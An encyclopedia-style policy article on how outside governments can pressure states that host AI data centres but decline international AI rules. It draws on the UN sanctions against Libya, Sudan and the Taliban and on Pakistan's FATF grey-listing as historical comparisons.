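# Pressure on states that host AI computing and decline international AI governance

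## What a host state controls, and which states decline AI rules

A host state is the state on whose territory an actor, a data centre or a server operates. Governments have long pressed host states to act against people and businesses on their territory, such as terrorist suspects, militant groups, fraud compounds and web hosts that serve criminals. In the 2020s, similar disputes began over artificial intelligence. The computers that train and run AI systems are located in particular countries, and some of those countries' governments do not want to follow rules that others write. As of late 2026, no global AI treaty binds any state, so anyone abroad who wants a data centre restricted has to deal with its host state.

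Only the host state has the power to search or shut down a data centre on its territory. International law bars a state from exercising its authority on another's territory without permission, a rule that the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court, set out in the Lotus case of 1927. Brazilian officers with a Brazilian court order can enter a data centre in Brazil, copy the records, seize the machines and shut the operating company, but a French officer with a French warrant has no authority there. Outsiders can persuade or compel the host state to act, or they can bypass it, for instance by refusing to sell the operator chips or by blocking the operator's service at their own borders. Bypassing the host state is often easier, but it leaves the building and the machines in place.

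### Leverage, and states that will not or cannot act

Leverage is the ability to change a state's conduct by threatening a loss, imposing one or offering a gain. A threat requires little of the sender if it works, but the target has to believe it. An imposed loss, such as a trade ban, usually hurts the sender too, and it changes the target's conduct only if the target expects relief after complying. An offered gain rewards the target for changing its conduct, but other states may start asking for the same reward. A government that controls chip exports can use all three methods on one host state by warning that it will stop granting licences, stopping them, or promising more.

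Whatever form the pressure takes, its strength depends on how much the target would lose by going without what is withheld. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, the second-tier AI chip from the American designer Nvidia, was still the best that China could buy under licence, but that there was "a paucity of orders" because China was building its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, a Reuters report). A licence gives little leverage over a buyer who hardly uses it. Bessent thought the Chinese chips were "probably many years behind", which may be right, though he is not a neutral judge. The low number of orders would also be consistent with a decision by Beijing to accept worse chips in exchange for independence.

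All of this assumes that the host state could comply if it chose to. An unwilling state has the means to act but declines. In 2013 Russia knew where Edward Snowden was and could have put him on a plane to the United States, but gave him asylum. An unable state lacks the means. In 2008 Somalia's transitional government had almost no navy and asked for help against the pirates on its coast, and the UN Security Council let foreign warships into Somali waters with that government's consent. Penalties suit unwilling states, but sanctions would not have given Somalia a coastguard. Unable states need money, training and equipment. An unwilling state can claim to be unable, so outsiders often have to guess which kind they are dealing with.

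For AI, a state's inability to enforce rules comes less from lost territory than from a lack of knowledge and legal powers. A large data centre draws so much electricity that any government in control of its territory can find it and turn it off, but finding out what the chips inside are doing is much harder. Under an arrangement called remote access, the operator may rent the chips to customers in another country, who use them without possessing them. A ministry without technical staff, or without the legal power to demand the operator's records, cannot enforce a rule about particular uses even if it wants to. Such gaps are common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers nineteen countries and the European Union, none of them home to a developer of the most capable models. Almost every body there responsible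 for evaluating AI models lacked the power to act on what it found.

### Training, inference and download

An AI data centre is a building full of specialised chips, wired together so that thousands of them can work on one problem, with enough power and cooling to run them. Its processing capacity is called compute. A data centre can serve several different purposes, and the effect of closing it depends on which purposes it serves.

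To train a model, chips process an enormous body of text or other data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output is good. Senate Bill 53, a 2025 California law, calls a model a "frontier model" if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Schwab and colleagues note. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, a chip doing useful work 40 per cent of the time would need about 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months.

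Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. A common rule of thumb is that each token (a word or a piece of one) takes two operations per active parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters, all active, therefore needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for a 1,000-token answer, or half a second of the same chip's work. In practice several chips share the job, because the model does not fit into the memory of one, and they work less efficiently than in training. Even so, answering a request takes far less computing than training the model. One request needs a handful of chips, and an operator can spread a popular service over many sites.

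An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Model-hosting providers are companies that store models for download or run them for remote users. Offering a model for download requires no AI chips. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters is a 200-gigabyte file, which an ordinary web server can distribute.

So the effect of a police raid depends on what the machines are used for. If the raid interrupts training, the operator loses time and can resume from a saved copy only after finding another cluster of similar size, which few places have. If it interrupts inference, users lose access until the operator rents machines elsewhere, and far more places have suitable ones. Seizing a download server stops new downloads from that server but doesn't affect copies that people already hold. The host state's power is therefore greatest over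 training and weakest over an open-weight model after its release. Timing also matters because a model acquires its dangerous capabilities in training, as Schwab and colleagues point out, and every system built on it inherits them.

By their account, developers build the most capable models mostly in the United States and China. Other host states matter mainly for running models, downloading them and renting chips to foreigners. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals by Chinese customers.

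### What a state can decline

A government can refuse to sign an agreement, sign it but not enforce it at home, accept a rule but keep inspectors out, or oppose global rules of any kind. A state that signed but does nothing has at least conceded the principle, so other parties can press it to keep its commitment, which they can't do with a state that rejects global rules altogether.

No AI agreement gives international inspectors a right to enter a data centre, so a host state's refusal of inspection is for now largely hypothetical. The nearest existing practice is the end-use check, in which American export officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether licensed goods are where they should be. These visits depend on the host government's consent.

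A state can also refuse to enforce only the rules it has, and most host states have few, so an outsider who complains that one fails to enforce its AI rules may find that none apply. In a working draft with data up to 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues sorted the AI provisions of twenty jurisdictions into four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas. However, only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. The prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so authorities mostly have to wait for harm before they can act.

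### The agreements on offer

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the closest thing to a global AI treaty. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. The convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit the location or size of data centres. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The other signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada.

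A state that signs the convention must also ratify it to become a party. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. According to the Council of Europe, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from its member states, and enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needed four more ratifications, including at least three from members. Even if all four had arrived on 24 October, the treaty could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

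Signatories owe little in the meantime. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty in form that so far works mainly as a signal. Governments gain some reputation by signing and have to change little at home. Signing still has some legal effect, because under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose before it ratifies. But the United States never ratified the Vienna Convention either, and according to Portfolio, the conference of parties that would oversee the AI convention is neither a court nor a sanctioning authority.

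The convention is looser still on private companies, which run most AI data centres. It requires each party to address the risks from private actors but lets the party choose how. The EU has declared that it will do so through its own AI Act, and Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations directly to private actors. Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". A state could therefore ratify the convention and comply with it by adopting only mild measures.

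China, Russia and India have not signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and nor have the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Singapore, which all host AI data centres that interest the US government. Part of the reason may be who negotiated the treaty, since a government that had no part in writing it can easily justify staying out. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in the negotiations, but Schwab and colleagues found that none were from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia.

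The United Nations' efforts are open to more states but impose fewer obligations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Every member state can attend the dialogue, but none is required to attend or to act on what is discussed.

Declarations from the AI summits are not binding either, but they show which states were willing to sign them. The United States and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which acknowledged the risk of serious harm from the most capable models. At the Paris summit of February 2025, China signed the closing statement, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined. The most recent text of this kind came from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which has no power to take binding decisions. Its 21 member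 economies met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Observers had expected China, as host, to push AI regulation, but according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026), the leaders' 23-point document only praises APEC's efforts to advance discussion of the subject.

### The United States and China

At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, according to *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. He has said this before. *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports his reason, that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. In the same speech, he conceded that the technology has "some bad elements" that need careful management,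 so his objection is to who manages it.

President Xi Jinping took the other side on the same day. He called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). At the 2025 APEC meeting, Xi promoted a global body to govern AI, Dawn reported at the time, while the United States rejected AI regulation in international bodies. But China has stayed out of the Council of Europe's convention, and the body it proposes would be of its own design, so its proposals do not show a general willingness to accept rules.

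The two governments do deal with each other directly, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced a further agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention this agreement, so for now only the American side's word supports it. Neither arrangement places a duty on third states that host data centres.

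Some analysts doubt that a broader agreement could bind the United States. Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, argues that international instruments cannot bind a federal government that treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic imperative. He advises other countries to work on how people deploy AI within their borders. Researchers at Chatham House, the London institute, are a little more hopeful. They think meaningful coordination could become feasible after a cross-border AI crisis if there are already institutions to build on.

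The American refusal matters most because the United States decides who may buy the most important AI chips. Other countries control parts of the supply chain, but none has as much leverage over so many host states. The United States uses its licences for its own ends. The November restrictions were meant to keep computing power from Chinese customers, and they included no request for host states to join an AI agreement. A government in the Gulf or Southeast Asia that turns down such an agreement is taking the same position as the United States.

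## Libya, Sudan and Afghanistan: UN sanctions over sheltered suspects

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the UN Security Council can give orders that bind every member state, which no AI agreement provides for. In the 1990s the Council told the rulers of Libya, Sudan and Afghanistan to give up people on their territory, and it imposed sanctions when they didn't. Libya handed over two men after seven years. Sudan never produced the three suspects the Council wanted, but it sent away Osama bin Laden, who moved to Afghanistan. The Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, refused to give him up.

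### Libya: the demands and the sanctions

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. Nine months later another bomb brought down a French airliner, UTA flight 772, over Niger and killed 171. In November 1991 the United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents with the Lockerbie bombing. Handing them over was awkward for Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's ruler since 1969, because a trial might trace their orders back to his government. A ruler would have a similar worry if outsiders wanted to investigate a data centre run by his security service.

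Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?* lists five demands the accusers made of Libya: surrender the two suspects, accept responsibility for its officials' actions, disclose what it knew, pay compensation and give up terrorism. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Libya also had to let a French magistrate question four suspects in France's own investigation of the UTA case.

The Security Council began by urging Libya to cooperate, in resolution 731 of January 1992. The vote was unanimous because the sponsors had waited for Cuba and Yemen to leave the Council at the end of 1991. Instead of cooperating, Libya went to the World Court and argued that a 1971 treaty on crimes against aircraft allowed it to try the suspects itself.

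Sanctions followed within weeks under UN Security Council resolution 748 (1992). From 15 April, every state had to block flights to and from Libya, stop supplying it with arms and aircraft parts, and reduce the staff at Libyan embassies. Ten members voted for the resolution, one more than the minimum, and five abstained, including China and India. In November 1993 the Council adopted resolution 883, which froze some Libyan assets abroad and banned the sale of certain equipment for oil terminals and refineries.

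Neither resolution stopped Libya from selling oil. Crude made up 85 per cent of the value of its exports in 1991, so an oil embargo would have been the heaviest penalty available. But Italy bought about a quarter of its imported oil from Libya, and Spain, Germany and France were also important customers. Hurd (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism*, says the Council left the trade alone because of these European purchases.

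It is hard to say how much the sanctions cost Libya. According to Jentleson and Whytock, its economy shrank by 30 per cent in 1993, inflation reached 50 per cent in 1994, and growth averaged less than 1 per cent a year from 1992 to 1998. They blame falling oil prices and Qaddafi's mismanagement as well as the sanctions. The timing partly supports this explanation, since the Council did not ban the oil equipment until November 1993, too late to explain that year's slump.

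The equipment ban may have hurt Libya more over time. MEES's *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Libya* (1993), a report in an oil-industry newsletter, predicted that a shortage of components could eventually hamper the oil exports that the Council had not banned. American firms had built much of Libya's oil industry, and the United States had imposed its own full embargo in 1986. By 1999 the head of Libya's national oil company was complaining that his engineers had used up their spare parts and were reconditioning parts from junkyards. Libya could keep selling oil while its equipment wore out. A ban on replacement chips would have roughly the same effect on a data centre that already had its first batch.

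### The offer of a trial in a third country

In March 1992, before any UN sanctions took effect, Qaddafi proposed letting a court in a neutral country try the two men. Washington and London did not take up the proposal. Many of the dead were American students going home for the holidays, and their families pressed politicians hard not to compromise. When Libya approached Gary Hart, a former US senator, the State Department told him there would be no talks until Libya turned over the bombers.

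By 1997 the sanctions were losing support. The Arab League and the Organization of African Unity wanted them lifted, and Russia called for a compromise over the trial, which Nelson Mandela, then South Africa's president, supported. In June 1998 African leaders resolved to stop observing the sanctions from September unless the two Western governments accepted a neutral venue. Madeleine Albright, then US secretary of state, later wrote that her government began to consider other options "as our prospects for maintaining sanctions dimmed".

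On 24 August 1998 the United States and Britain offered to hold the trial before a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands. Three Scottish judges would replace the jury, and the court would otherwise follow Scots law. The United Nations press release *Security Council Welcomes Joint United Kingdom/United States Initiative* (1998) records that the Council endorsed the plan three days later in resolution 1192. The Council promised to suspend the sanctions as soon as the men arrived and Libya had satisfied the French investigators. If the men did not arrive promptly, it would consider further measures.

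Each side could claim to have got its own terms. Libya's representative told the Council that the other side had at last agreed to what Libya had accepted for years, while the two Western governments kept their judges and their law. The offer also made it much harder for Libya's friends to defend a Libyan refusal, because they had spent years asking for a neutral venue and now had one. The American representative called on them to urge Libya to hand over the suspects.

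Qaddafi still took seven months. According to Jentleson and Whytock, he suspected that his opponents would see a concession as weakness and then demand his removal. Mandela and Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, gave him assurances. In a February 1999 letter, Annan passed on the two governments' promise not to question the suspects about anything unrelated to the trial or use them to undermine the Libyan regime. The suspects landed in the Netherlands on 5 April 1999, nearly seven years after the flight ban began, and the UN suspended its sanctions. In January 2001 the court convicted one of them and acquitted the other.

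Some critics thought the deal conceded too much to Libya. On the day of the handover, Takeyh (1999), in *An End to the Lockerbie Morass?*, a note for the Washington Institute think tank, objected that even a conviction would in effect exonerate the regime and end the sanctions. Two months later, in *After Lockerbie*, Takeyh (1999) pointed out that the resolutions had required more than surrendering the suspects, and predicted that the suspended sanctions would never return.

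He was right that they would not return, but Libya did not get off as lightly as he feared. In 2003 it accepted civil liability for the bombing and agreed to pay the families $2.7 billion. The Council had only suspended its sanctions, so the United States could still offer to have them permanently removed in exchange for a settlement. The separate American embargo remained in force throughout.

### What moved Libya

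Scholars disagree about how much of this the sanctions achieved. Jentleson and Whytock call Libya the strongest success for coercive diplomacy since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They define coercive diplomacy as offers combined with pressure that may include limited force but stops short of full-scale war. In one count they cite, it succeeded 32 per cent of the time.

Their case rests on comparing Libya in the 1980s with Libya in the 1990s. In the 1980s the United States embargoed Libyan oil, bombed the country in 1986 and tried to bring Qaddafi down, with little help from Europe. Libya found other buyers, and Italy's share of its oil rose from 19 per cent in 1980 to 33 per cent in 1987. The air strikes strengthened Qaddafi against his rivals at home, and the Lockerbie bombing followed two years later. In the 1990s Washington asked for policy changes that Qaddafi could survive, and the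 UN made the sanctions nearly universal. Libya's policy changed substantially only once each concession earned a definite reward. On this view the promise to leave Qaddafi in power was essential. In 2011 Britain and the United States joined the air campaign that helped rebels overthrow him, which can only have made such promises harder for other rulers to believe.

Jentleson and Whytock also give weight to Libya's domestic needs. In the mid-1990s, reformers who wanted foreign investment opposed hard-liners who wanted to keep defying the West. Islamist groups were attacking the government, and parts of the army had tried to overthrow it. In 1998 the oil price fell to $12 a barrel, and Qaddafi sided with the reformers. Sanctions could work on him because influential Libyans had come to blame isolation for keeping them poor.

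Hurd argues that Libya turned its opponents' own language against them. It appealed to due process, the presumption of innocence and respect for international law, and persuaded a growing number of governments that the sanctions were unjust. As those governments withdrew their support, the United States and Britain, in his account, had to choose between a hard line on Libya and the credibility of the Security Council, which they needed for other purposes. To protect the Council's credibility, they accepted a compromise that they had previously rejected.

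The events of 1992 support Hurd on this point. Qaddafi suggested a neutral venue that year, seven years before the handover, so his accusers changed their position more than he did between 1992 and 1998. But Hurd also says that getting the sanctions removed was the central goal of Libyan foreign policy for nearly a decade, and without the sanctions Qaddafi would have had little reason to hand over his own officers. Nobody tested his first offer, so we can't know whether he meant it. The sanctions probably made him want a deal, and the Dutch venue and the assurances gave him one he could accept.

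There has been more public argument about why Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003 than about why it handed over the suspects in 1999. US Vice President Dick Cheney credited the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan with the weapons decision, while Informed Comment (2003), the historian Juan Cole's blog, credited economic pressure. Whichever explanation is right, neither war can explain the handover of the suspects, because both wars began after it.

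### Sudan: the suspects vanish and bin Laden moves

On 26 June 1995 gunmen attacked the motorcade of Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. He survived. Ethiopia blamed an Egyptian militant group and said that three of the suspects had taken refuge in Sudan, whose Islamist government had opened the country to militants from across the Arab world. In resolution 1044 of 31 January 1996, the Security Council called on Sudan to extradite the three to Ethiopia and to stop sheltering terrorists.

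Sudan replied that it could not find the three men. That may have been an excuse, since Sudan had shown that it could give up someone it sheltered. In August 1994 it had let French agents take away Carlos the Jackal, a Venezuelan militant living in Khartoum. But three men in hiding may have been harder to find than someone so well known, and nobody outside the Sudanese government could be sure whether it was telling the truth.

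The penalties on Sudan were mild. In resolution 1054 of 26 April 1996, the Security Council told all states to reduce the staff of Sudanese embassies and restrict the travel of Sudanese officials. In resolution 1070, that August, it approved a ban on flights abroad by Sudanese aircraft, to start on a date it would set later. It never set one, largely because members worried about the effect on civilians in a poor country at war. Sudan therefore faced embarrassment and the threat of a flight ban, but none of the economic damage that Libya suffered. China and Russia abstained on both resolutions.

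Bin Laden, a wealthy Saudi who was not one of the three suspects, had lived in Sudan since the early 1990s. He ran businesses there and built up al-Qaeda, his network of militants. The United States, Egypt and Saudi Arabia complained to the Sudanese government about him. In May 1996, about three weeks after the Council adopted resolution 1054, he flew to Jalalabad in eastern Afghanistan.

The timing suggests that the pressure worked, though it doesn't show which part. Sudan wanted better relations with Washington and Riyadh, and both had been pressing it for months, so the Council's travel restrictions may have added little. Sudanese officials later claimed to have offered bin Laden to the United States, but the 9/11 Commission found no credible evidence for this. No American court had yet indicted him, and the US ambassador had instructions only to ask for his expulsion, which Sudan carried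 out.

Bin Laden's departure from Sudan is a clear case of displacement, in which a restricted actor moves to another territory, owner or name. Sudan did part of what outsiders wanted, and the danger moved to Afghanistan. In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. The plot began before the move, since bin Laden's men had scouted the Nairobi embassy while he still lived in Khartoum. Moving also cost him much of his money, but Afghanistan gave him room for large training camps and a host far less open to pressure than Sudan.

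Outsiders had treated his expulsion as a success without settling where he would go next. They could make the same mistake with any activity that is easy to move, such as running a trained AI model on rented chips.

Sudan never met the original demand to hand over the three suspects. The Council lifted the sanctions anyway on 28 September 2001, with the support of Ethiopia and Egypt. By then Sudan was cooperating with American intelligence, and the United States abstained, letting the resolution pass.

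### Afghanistan: the Taliban refuse

The Taliban, an Islamist movement, captured Kabul in September 1996, a few months after bin Laden arrived. They soon held most of the country, but only Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates recognised them as its government. As Jentleson and Whytock note, Libya, still under sanctions itself, issued the first Interpol arrest warrant for bin Laden in 1998, over the killing of two German agents in Tripoli. An American court indicted him that November for the embassy bombings. The same month, the Taliban's chief justice cleared him, saying nobody had supplied evidence against him.

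In resolution 1267 of 15 October 1999, the Council unanimously demanded that the Taliban hand over bin Laden. They could send him to a country that had indicted him, or to any other country that would arrest him and bring him to justice. This gave them at least as much choice of venue as Libya had, so a dislike of American courts can't by itself explain their refusal. From 14 November, other states had to freeze the Taliban's funds and turn away their aircraft.

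When this failed, the Council went further in resolution 1333 of 19 December 2000, with China and Malaysia abstaining. The resolution banned arms supplies to Taliban territory, which left the Taliban's enemies in the civil war free to buy weapons. It also stopped most flights, closed the Taliban's offices abroad, froze bin Laden's assets and demanded the closure of the training camps. The Taliban still refused to hand him over. After al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001, the Taliban rejected an American ultimatum, and the bombing of Afghanistan began on 7 October. They lost power within weeks without handing him over.

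One explanation for the refusal is that the Taliban had little to lose. They had few assets abroad and a tiny airline, and most of their trade crossed the land borders, which the sanctions left open. But they did want things from other governments, above all recognition and Afghanistan's seat at the UN. They could also enforce an expensive order. In July 2000 their leader, Mullah Omar, banned the growing of opium poppies, and the next harvest in Taliban territory almost disappeared. Many observers took the ban as a bid for recognition, which never came. Nobody made a firm offer of recognition in return for bin Laden, so it is unknown whether the Taliban would have handed him over for one.

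The Taliban also relied on bin Laden, who supplied Arab fighters for the civil war. The 9/11 Commission reported an estimate that al-Qaeda paid the Taliban $10 million to $20 million a year, a large sum for a government with almost no tax revenue. But some senior Taliban resented bin Laden for bringing sanctions and air strikes on them, so his value to the movement was debatable.

Omar said his faith did not allow him to surrender a Muslim guest to unbelievers, and Pashtun custom also requires a host to protect someone who has asked for shelter. But Prince Turki al-Faisal, then head of Saudi intelligence, says Omar agreed in principle in June 1998 to give bin Laden up, then went back on it after the United States fired missiles at Afghan training camps that August. The Taliban denied having made any such promise. If Turki is right, Omar was willing to negotiate at first, and the American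 attack hardened his position, much as the 1986 bombing had helped Qaddafi.

Pakistan's support made the sanctions easier to bear. It supplied the Taliban with fuel, money and military advisers, and most of their goods crossed its long border with Afghanistan, so enforcing the arms embargo depended on a government that was arming them. But Pakistan's influence was limited. In September 2001, after siding with Washington, it sent a delegation to ask Omar for bin Laden. The delegation returned without him, though some doubt how hard it tried.

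Money and trade largely explain why the Taliban ignored the sanctions of 1999 and 2000, which threatened little of their income. Neither explains why Omar still refused to hand over bin Laden in September 2001, when he stood to lose the whole country, far more than al-Qaeda could ever pay him.

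## Pakistan: financial listing and the conviction of militant leaders, 2018–2022

Pakistan armed the Taliban while they were under UN sanctions, and was home to militant groups that attacked India. The best-known militant leader there was Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba, which India and the United States hold responsible for killing 166 people in Mumbai in November 2008. The UN Security Council put Saeed on a sanctions list within weeks, but for the next decade he preached and led rallies in Pakistan, with occasional spells of house arrest. In June 2018, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that cannot fine a state or freeze its money, put Pakistan on a public list. In February 2020, a court in Lahore sent Saeed to prison for terrorist financing.

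### How the Financial Action Task Force works

The G7 countries founded FATF in 1989 to stop drug traffickers from laundering their profits, and in 2001 its members added terrorist financing to its work. Its 40 Recommendations, which are not a treaty, set out the laws and institutions a country needs, from customer checks in banks to the freezing of terrorists' assets. FATF has only about forty members, but nine regional bodies apply the same standards, so the system covers more than 200 jurisdictions. Pakistan belongs to one of these bodies, the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG), and has no vote in FATF. A host state outside an AI agreement could likewise be judged by rules it has no vote on if the agreement's members decided to assess outsiders, although Pakistan had at least accepted FATF's standards when it joined the APG.

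Roughly once a decade, experts from other countries review each jurisdiction's laws and how well they work. FATF's members can then place a country with serious weaknesses on one of two lists. A country on the grey list has promised, at a high political level, to complete an agreed action plan by set dates. For a country on the blacklist, FATF asks all governments to make their banks apply extra checks and, in the worst cases, to restrict business with the country. Until October 2022, only Iran and North Korea were on the blacklist.

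The grey list does not forbid anything, whereas the US Treasury's 2025 order cut Cambodia's Huione Group off from American banks. FATF's *Improving Global AML/CFT Compliance* (2019), the statement that accompanies the grey list, only encouraged members to consider the information in their own risk analysis and did not ask for extra checks on the listed countries.

Banks react anyway because their regulators punish them for handling criminal money. A Pakistani company usually receives dollars through an account that its bank holds with a larger foreign bank. After a listing, the foreign bank may have to examine more of the payments through that account, and it may close the account if the fees no longer cover the work, a practice bankers call de-risking. Banks had a recent reason to worry about Pakistan, because in September 2017 New York's financial regulator fined Habib Bank, Pakistan's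 largest, $225 million over weak controls, and Habib gave up its New York branch.

The political scientist Julia Morse calls this process market enforcement. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she argues that it works when banks trust the assessor and the listed state has to compete for their money. International Law Reporter (2022), summarising her later book, adds that banks in the listed country lose foreign credit and so lobby their government for new laws. Morse found that listing significantly increased the number of states that made terrorist financing a crime, though passing such a law is easier than jailing a militant leader with armed followers.

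An AI version of this mechanism would need an assessor that chip sellers, lenders and cloud customers trusted enough to act on its judgements, and no such body exists yet.

### From listing to removal

Pakistan had already been on FATF's grey list from 2008 to 2010 and from 2012 to 2015. In February 2018 the United States and several European allies proposed a third listing. FATF passed a motion identifying Pakistan's weaknesses, and the two sides then had until June to agree on an action plan, according to the Wilson Center's *Now That It's Headed to the Grey List*. The Lowy Institute reported that even China and Saudi Arabia, Pakistan's closest friends, did not oppose the listing.

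The plan had 27 items, which FATF's *Improving Global AML/CFT Compliance* (2018) grouped under ten headings. Some were routine, such as catching cash couriers and unlicensed money-transfer businesses. Others directly affected Pakistan's relations with its militants. Investigators and prosecutors had to target people and organisations under UN sanctions, and the courts had to impose sentences severe enough to deter others. Pakistan also had to freeze the assets of those under sanctions and cut off the resources of any facilities they controlled. FATF named no one, but Saeed, whose charities ran schools, clinics and ambulances, was an obvious example.

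Pakistan missed deadlines in January and May 2019, and in June FATF gave it until October to complete its action plan, according to the South Asia Terrorism Portal's *FATF tells Pakistan to complete action plan by October* (2019). By October every deadline had passed, and Pakistan had largely completed only five of the plan's 27 items. FATF demanded the rest by February 2020 and said it might otherwise call on all governments to have their banks give "special attention" to business with Pakistan. FATF's president told reporters that this could mean blacklisting, according to The Express Tribune.

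The threat of blacklisting was weaker than it sounded. Sputnik (2019), a Russian state outlet, reported that a country could avoid the blacklist with the support of three others, and that China, Turkey and Malaysia had backed Pakistan. If so, Pakistan had only the minimum support it needed, and losing one backer would have exposed it to blacklisting. The support of these three countries was not enough to get Pakistan off the grey list.

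In 2020, Pakistan's parliament tightened the rules on money laundering and on carrying out UN sanctions, made it easier to share evidence with foreign prosecutors, and brought religious endowments in the capital under closer supervision. The Senate, where the opposition had a majority, rejected two of the bills in August. The government passed them in September by calling a joint sitting of both houses.

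By June 2021 FATF counted 26 of the 27 items as complete. The remaining one concerned investigating and prosecuting senior leaders of groups under UN sanctions. That month FATF also gave Pakistan a second plan with seven items, mostly about money laundering, bringing the total to 34. TRT World's *Global terror financing watchdog keeps Pakistan on 'grey list'* reported that in June 2022 FATF accepted that Pakistan had completed both plans but kept it on the list until inspectors had visited. FATF (2022) announced Pakistan's removal on 21 October, after more than four years on the list.

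### What grey-listing costs

The most frequently cited estimate comes from an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021). It used quarterly figures for foreign investment and lending in emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. The main difficulty was separating the effect of a listing from that of a world recession or a falling credit rating, which can also deter investors around the same time.

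To deal with this, they built 2,842 possible control variables from data on exchange rates, reserves, credit ratings, foreign interest rates and similar factors. They then used lasso, a statistical method that drops variables that add little to a prediction, to select first the variables that best predicted capital inflows and then those that best predicted listing. Finally, they estimated the effect of listing with an ordinary regression that controlled for all the variables selected in either step.

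The paper found that inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans all fell. The drop is comparable to what many emerging economies suffered in a bad quarter of the 2008 financial crisis.

The figure warrants caution because only 0.7 per cent of the observations involved a listing. It also depends on the period measured. The main estimate covers three quarters on either side of the announcement, and it shrinks to 4.8 per cent with a window of one quarter on either side. In a simpler analysis in the same paper, inflows recovered soon after the initial drop, and outflows also fell, which offset part of the loss. The data end before Pakistan's third listing, so they can't be used to estimate what that listing cost.

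A later study by Lagarda and Verastegui, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), found a smaller effect. They used a related method and also compared flows just before and just after FATF published each listing. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, between a sixth and a third of the IMF paper's estimate. Their estimate may be lower partly because they tried to exclude whatever banks had already done during FATF's evaluation. After a country left the list, only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost flows came back.

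Other researchers doubt that the list affects financial flows much. In *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) re-ran the models behind the market-enforcement theory. In the later version of this work, they found no significant link between listing and foreign bank lending, investment or World Bank aid. They argue that a warning about a whole country adds little because banks have many competing lists to consult and can buy detailed risk profiles of individual customers. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) reports some negative correlations, mainly between 2008 and 2015, and some positive ones later, but warns against treating either as proof of an effect.

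For Pakistan alone, the usual estimate of the losses from grey-listing is $38 billion. It comes from a paper by the economist Naafey Sardar for Tabadlab, an Islamabad think tank. The estimate covers all three listings since 2008, as Rana (2021) reported in *FATF grey-listing caused '$38b losses'*, though some articles give it as the cost since 2018. Sardar told Asia Times that it was the cumulative loss of GDP between 2008 and 2019. Pakistan spent almost seven of those years on the list, so the estimate works out at about $5.5 billion for each year of listing.

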